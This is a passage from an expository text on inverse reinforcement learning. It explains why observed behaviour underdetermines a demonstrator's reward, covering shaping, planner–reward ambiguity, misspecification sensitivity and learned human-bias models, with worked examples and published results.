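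The data can sometimes refute this assumption. The sluggish demonstrator moves with probability 0.4 in state 1, which implies D = −0.45, and with probability 0.1 in state 2, which implies D = 2.44. No reward on states alone can produce both values, so the reward must also depend on the agent's actions. Agreement between the two values would not prove the assumption, because the original demonstrator's values agree even if its true reward is the myopic or the lopsided one.

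Fu, Luo and Levine relied on this assumption when they introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2018. The method divides the critic's score for a step into three parts:

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

If the world is deterministic and the reward depends only on the state, the logarithm of an entropy-regularised agent's action probability has the same form, with g as the reward and h as the value function. Fu and colleagues argued that g therefore recovers the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are *decomposable*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, and the dynamics are decomposable if chains of links connect all the states.

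Cao and colleagues found that this condition isn't always enough. Suppose an agent has only one action, which leads to a random state. All the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so we can't learn anything about its reward from its behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved that linked states are enough if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

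Linked states are necessary too. If every step takes the agent from day to night or from night to day, adding c to the reward for each day and subtracting c/γ from the reward for each night doesn't affect its choices.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists often assume that they know the reward of a reference action in every state, such as zero for buying nothing. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) proved that this assumption leaves exactly one reward. Knowing the average reward of the actions in each state, with any fixed weights, is also enough.

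If the assumed value is wrong, the rest of the reward will be too. The table shows the rewards that different assumptions give for the original demonstrator, and what each predicts if γ falls to 0.

| Assumption | State 1, stay | State 1, move | State 2, stay | State 2, move | Probability of moving from state 1 when γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the state matters | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.5 |
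| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | Over 0.999 |
| Moving is worth 0 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.67 |

Setting the reward for staying to zero is a substantive assumption, because it implies that the agent values a move to state 2 at 13.86 and a move back at −13.86.

Some questions can be answered without choosing between these rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues show that every reward that fits gives the same prediction when an option is removed but the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. For example, if someone locked the door out of state 2, making it impossible to move from there, the original demonstrator would move from state 1 with probability 0.76 under every reward in the table. Van der Laan and colleagues derive confidence intervals for such predictions.

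Suppose instead that the agent can still try the door but never gets through. This changes the dynamics, and the agent may be rewarded for trying. The myopic reward now predicts a probability of 0.80, the state reward predicts 0.87, and the lopsided reward predicts more than 0.999.

### Choosing a central reward

An observer with no further data and no reason to favour any assumption still needs a rule for choosing what to do in a new environment. Many methods use whichever reward their search finds that fits the data. A cautious observer could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit, but this policy can be hard to compute and overly conservative.

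Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead average the rewards that fit the demonstrations. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the policy that is best for the average reward also has the smallest average loss. The set of fitting rewards is unbounded, so they first have to limit it. Requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1 would make some demonstrator policies more likely than others before any data is seen, so they limit the values of states and the differences between actions.

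For an exactly optimal demonstrator, the average, or *centroid*, is then 1 for the action the demonstrator takes in each visited state and 0 for any other action there. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, it is the myopic reward, up to scale and a constant. Estimating the centroid requires only the recorded demonstrations.

In a new environment, however, the centroid favours repeating the demonstrator's actions even when their effects have changed. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where they reversed every direction, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policy still largely repeated the demonstrator's actions.

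The same thing happens if *stay* and *move* swap effects in the two-state world. A learner that plans with the myopic reward keeps choosing *move* in state 1, which now leaves it there forever. If the demonstrator wanted to be in state 2, the learner loses 1.54 on every step. The centroid is a reasonable compromise among the possible rewards, but averaging them adds no evidence about which is true.

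### Small changes can have large effects

Skalse and Abate proved that an inferred reward is not guaranteed to be safe to use even in an environment that is almost the same as the original. Even with unlimited data from one environment, an observer can infer a reward that fits the data perfectly but leads to the wrong optimal policy after any change in the discount factor, however small. The only exception is an environment in which actions don't affect what happens next.

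The formula for the odds of moving shows why. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the odds become 4 exp(−0.01D). Rewards with any value of D fit the original demonstrator equally well. If D = 1,000, the probability of moving from state 1 would fall from 0.8 to 0.0002.

Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small changes in the dynamics when the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose half of all moves fail, and the inferred reward includes 1,000 for each success and −1,000 for each failure. These amounts average zero, so they don't affect behaviour. If the success rate rises to 51%, they average 20 per attempt, enough to outweigh the other rewards.

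These worst cases depend on very large rewards. If the observer has good reason to believe that D lies between −10 and 10, the predicted probability of moving is between 0.78 and 0.82 after the same fall in γ to 0.89.

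## Demonstrators whose rationality is unknown

All the methods for narrowing down a reward assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, but the observer doesn't know this when the demonstrator is human. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes nearly optimal behaviour may conclude that the student likes losing sleep over missed deadlines. Most people would say that the student misjudged how long the work would take. That judgement relies on knowing how people plan, which the student's actions alone don't show.

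### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between reward and behaviour a *planner*. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, π = p(R). It includes everything about how the demonstrator decides, including biases and mistakes. Their argument has four premises:

1. Behaviour comes from a planner and a reward together, and the observer sees only the resulting policy.
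2. Every reward fits every policy, given a suitable planner.
3. Some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would find reasonable is more complex than that.

If all four are true, an observer who prefers the simplest explanation will not choose the reasonable one. The argument assumes that the observer knows the policy and the dynamics perfectly, so it does not depend on a shortage of data.

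The second premise holds because a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π is compatible with any reward. The table gives five pairs that fit the strict demonstrator, which always moves in state 1 and stays in state 2. The last column describes what a machine would do if it tried to help by maximising the inferred reward.

| Planner | Reward | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|
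| Rational: seeks the highest total | 1 for each step in state 2 | Go to state 2 |
| Anti-rational: seeks the lowest total | −1 for each step in state 2 | Stay out of state 2 |
| Indifferent: returns this policy for any reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Greedy: seeks the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the demonstrator takes | Repeat the demonstrator's actions |
| Anti-greedy: seeks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the demonstrator takes | Avoid the demonstrator's actions |

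The machine can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. For any policy, the return it loses under some reward plus the return it loses under the negative of that reward equals the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so one of the two losses is at least half the gap. In the two-state world, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the gap can be as large as 20, so every policy risks losing at least 10.

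### Why simplicity doesn't exclude the absurd pairs

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of an object.

Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to the shortest program for a planner-reward pair that fits the policy gives a program for the policy itself. Adding "ignore the reward" and "set the reward to zero" turns that into a program for the indifferent pair, which is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair of all. The same reasoning covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Reversing a reasonable pair takes only two minus signs, one to negate the reward and one to make the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given.

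These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express the steps above briefly, as ordinary languages can. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy does.

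They support the fourth premise with informal arguments. A reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and between people, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. An account of someone's biases therefore includes choices that their behaviour doesn't determine. Despite long efforts, nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving such an account from behaviour.

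### Why more environments don't help

Observing an entropy-regularised agent in a second environment can reveal its reward because the observer knows the planner and holds it fixed. If the planner is unknown, the observer cannot rule out the reversed pair, in which both the planner and the reward are negated, because it predicts the same behaviour as the original pair in every environment. Suppose one agent prefers actions with a high value under R, and another, equally noisy agent prefers actions with a low value under −R. The two choose every action with the same probability whether the discount factor γ is 0.9 or 0, and whether or not moves sometimes fail.

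Observing the demonstrator in several environments doesn't rule out the indifferent planner either. If we treat the environment as part of the state, one large policy describes what the demonstrator does in every environment. The planner that always returns this policy fits every observation, and it is again only a few instructions longer than the simplest pair. Amin and Singh choose the environments in their experiments, but they avoid this problem only because they assume an optimal agent.

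### Is the reasonable pair really more complex?

The fourth premise is the weakest. The argument needs the reasonable pair to be more complex than the simplest program for the behaviour, and it may not be, even if it is very complex. If the brain works by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the simplest program for a person's behaviour might do the same. Each absurd pair would then consist of that program plus a few instructions, and the reasonable pair would be the simplest.

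The argument also seems to prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but they could instead start from an empty universe and add a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. This explanation is only slightly longer than the shortest description of history, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

The best defence of the premise is that a reasonable pair determines both behaviour and how far each choice falls short of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this shortfall is trivial for the absurd pairs, either zero or the same at every step. If no short procedure can calculate a person's mistakes from their behaviour, the reasonable pair must contain extra information and so must be longer. Past failures to find such a procedure are some evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

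The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because its complexity stays close to that of the reasonable pair, however complex that pair is. But if each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a reversed pair that is five bits longer is 32 times less likely, and one that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann treat pairs as comparable if their lengths differ by less than some constant, which they don't estimate. It is also unclear which pair is shorter, since a planner that minimises a reward function is as easy to write as one that maximises it.

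### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a plausible reward or a reasonable way to pursue it. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is.

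One possible source of such assumptions is how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. Her call is consistent with both of these exactly opposite rewards. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether Alice's estimate came from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would first have to know which processes in her brain represent what.

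In 2015, Paul Christiano described the *easy goal inference problem*, which assumes that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open, even though it assumes better data than we would ever have.

A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes, so improving accuracy, the usual goal in machine learning, isn't enough for a machine to do better than the person. The machine also needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore considered this model of human error the main part of the problem, and thought it was probably no easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one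 place to another, where people are roughly rational, but Christiano doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

None of this affects a learner that only has to match its demonstrator. Behavioural cloning needs no view about what the demonstrator wants.

### Mistaken models of a person

An observer who does commit to a behavioural model can still be wrong about what a person can do, knows or is planning, as Steinhardt and Evans described in 2017. Someone who walks to a café and finds it closed will seem to like walking if the observer assumes they knew its opening hours. If the observer wrongly believes that the person could have taken some action, the person will seem to have had a reason to avoid it.

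They also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. The observer knows how unpleasant the work is and tries to infer how much the person values finishing. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of delay, an observer who assumes the person is rational apart from some random noise is very confident that the person doesn't care about the task. When the person finally finishes it, this observer attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to an estimate close to the initial guess. An observer who allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate discomforts and rewards, never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

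Testing a model's predictions may not expose the error. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts their behavior correctly on 99% of the days, while one that includes the goal but has some details wrong may do worse.

### Beliefs and preferences

The closed café illustrates a wider problem, since behaviour depends on what people believe as well as what they want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists handle it. Without further restrictions, an agent's policy doesn't determine its reward, its beliefs about the effects of its actions and its discount factor together. In the two-state world, the policy gives only two numbers, which aren't enough to determine the four in the reward, the four in the beliefs and the discount factor.

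The original demonstrator's behaviour fits a preference for state 2, worth 1.54 per step, if it correctly believes that *move* changes the state. If it instead confuses the two actions, believing that *move* leaves it where it is and *stay* takes it to the other state, the same behaviour fits a preference for state 1, also worth 1.54 per step. It would then be choosing *move* in state 1 because it wants to remain there.

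Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs from records of what happened. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. It is doubtful for anyone new to a situation, and an observer who relied on it would misread the visitor to the closed café.

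An observer who already knows the reward can instead infer the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, though few activities outside sport have such an obvious reward. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how each server thought the direction of a serve would affect the chance of winning.

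### How much error is tolerable

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so the usefulness of inverse reinforcement learning depends on how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* states that if slight errors can cause large errors in the reward, researchers should probably give up on the method for learning human preferences.

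Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, turn this into a mathematical question. Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the one that the demonstrator really follows. Each takes a reward and returns a policy. They call f *ε-robust* to g if four conditions are met:

- Any reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour under f is within a distance ε of the true reward.
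- Any two rewards that produce the same behaviour under f are within ε of each other, so the observer would do well if f were correct.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
- The two models differ for at least some rewards.

The definition needs a distance between rewards that reflects how differently they rank policies. Subtracting one reward's values from the other's doesn't measure this, because multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly without changing the ranking, while a tiny reward and its negative have nearly equal values but opposite rankings. Skalse and Abate use a *STARC distance*, which is computed in three steps.

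1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping, or by how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states. Choose the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by the square root of that sum, so that scale no longer matters. A reward of zero stays as it is.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If each reward favours some policies over others, the distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the rankings are exactly opposite. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

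When the demonstrator is assumed to be entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational, a mistake in that assumption is provably tolerable exactly when the real demonstrator behaves as the assumed kind of agent would if its reward differed by no more than ε.

A wrong noise level passes this test, however large the error. For example, if the observer assumes that the original demonstrator is twice as random as it really is, the inferred preference for state 2 doubles from 1.54 to 3.08, but doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are better.

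A wrong discount factor fails the test, however small the error. Suppose the original demonstrator has γ = 0.9 and prefers state 2, but the observer assumes γ = 0.89. Let D be the value of state 2 minus that of state 1 under the reward that the observer infers. Since shaping is free, any value of D fits. When we evaluate the inferred reward with the correct discount factor, it is equivalent to a payment of

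1.39 + 0.01D

for each arrival in state 2. If D is above about −139, the payment is positive and the inferred reward ranks every policy correctly. If D is below −139, the payment is negative and the ranking is exactly reversed. The distance jumps from 0 to 1. Reducing the error in γ to 0.001 moves the threshold to about −1,390 but doesn't remove it. Skalse and Abate prove that no such observer can guarantee a distance below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

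They prove the same for any error in the dynamics when the reward can depend on the next state, because rewards for success and failure that cancel out at the assumed success rate don't cancel out at the true one.

Small errors in the observed policy can also lead an observer to infer the opposite reward. An entropy-regularised agent that gains 0.01 for each step in state 2 moves from state 1 with probability 0.502, and one that loses 0.01 per step moves with probability 0.498. Telling these opposite rewards apart takes on the order of 100,000 observations. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, because almost all of a large reward may be shaping.

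These failures rule out guarantees, but an observer can often do better than the worst case. Behaviour close to a coin toss reveals little about preferences, and a careful observer would report that. Restricting the reward also helps. If the observer with the wrong discount factor assumes that only the state matters, the inferred preference for state 2 is 1.56 instead of 1.54, and the ranking is correct. Skalse and Abate mention such restrictions as a possible solution, but the true reward has to satisfy them.

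### Learning the bias from data

An observer could try to learn a model of human error instead of choosing one. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators whose true rewards they knew. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

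The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. The six kinds of demonstrator were an optimal one, a short-sighted one, one overconfident about where its moves would take it, one underconfident about this, and two hyperbolic discounters, one that foresaw its own temptations and one that didn't. Each also had a noisy version. The learned planner was a neural network built to imitate value iteration. One algorithm trained the planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards for another 1,000. The other had no known rewards, so it first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

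The score is the true reward that an optimal planner earns when it plans with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the published results averaged over the six demonstrators in each group.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes a noisily rational one | 75 | 85 | 80 |
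| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planning, assuming an optimal demonstrator | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner gave the best overall average. But for demonstrators without noise, it did no better than a network that assumed they were optimal, even though five of the six had a systematic bias or a short planning horizon. Exact planning with the same wrong assumption scored 9 points higher than either. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Learning the planner helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters, scoring about 99% when some rewards were known, compared with 75% to 77% for assuming noisy rationality.

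One variant shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It trained the planner and the rewards together without starting from an optimal agent, and its average score fell to 2.6%, so it had learned almost nothing about the reward. Yet for the optimal demonstrator, it predicted actions in new grids correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal agent.

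### Modelling the bias by hand

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much an observer gains from having the right model of a bias. They simulated biases by altering one part of value iteration at a time. For example, an optimistic agent overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted one plans only a few steps ahead. The observer started with a small set of possible rewards and updated their probabilities with Bayes' rule. The main test used 64 possible rewards in random worlds with ten states and two actions.

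An observer who wrongly assumed that the demonstrator was noisily rational could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour, by becoming confident in the wrong reward. With two equally likely rewards, an observer who learns nothing has a log loss of 0.69, while one who becomes 99% sure of the wrong reward has a log loss of 4.6.

When the learner modeled the bias correctly, some biased demonstrators revealed more about their reward than a rational one did. In the random worlds, every type of bias but one improved reward inference at some setting. A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much speed mattered, and planned three, five or seven steps ahead.

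| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.35 |

Guessing among four rewards gives a log loss of 1.39, so the driver who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about the reward. That driver merged between two cars whatever the reward was. The short-sighted drivers also merged, except when speed mattered a great deal. Then they left the road to overtake. The similarity scores come from a separate method that estimates a single reward.

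The model of the bias didn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer who knew that the demonstrator was short-sighted but modelled the wrong kind of short-sightedness. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, because the observer considered only a few modest rewards and the true one was always among them. The researchers also had to tell the observer what kind of bias to expect, which was easy because they had programmed it.
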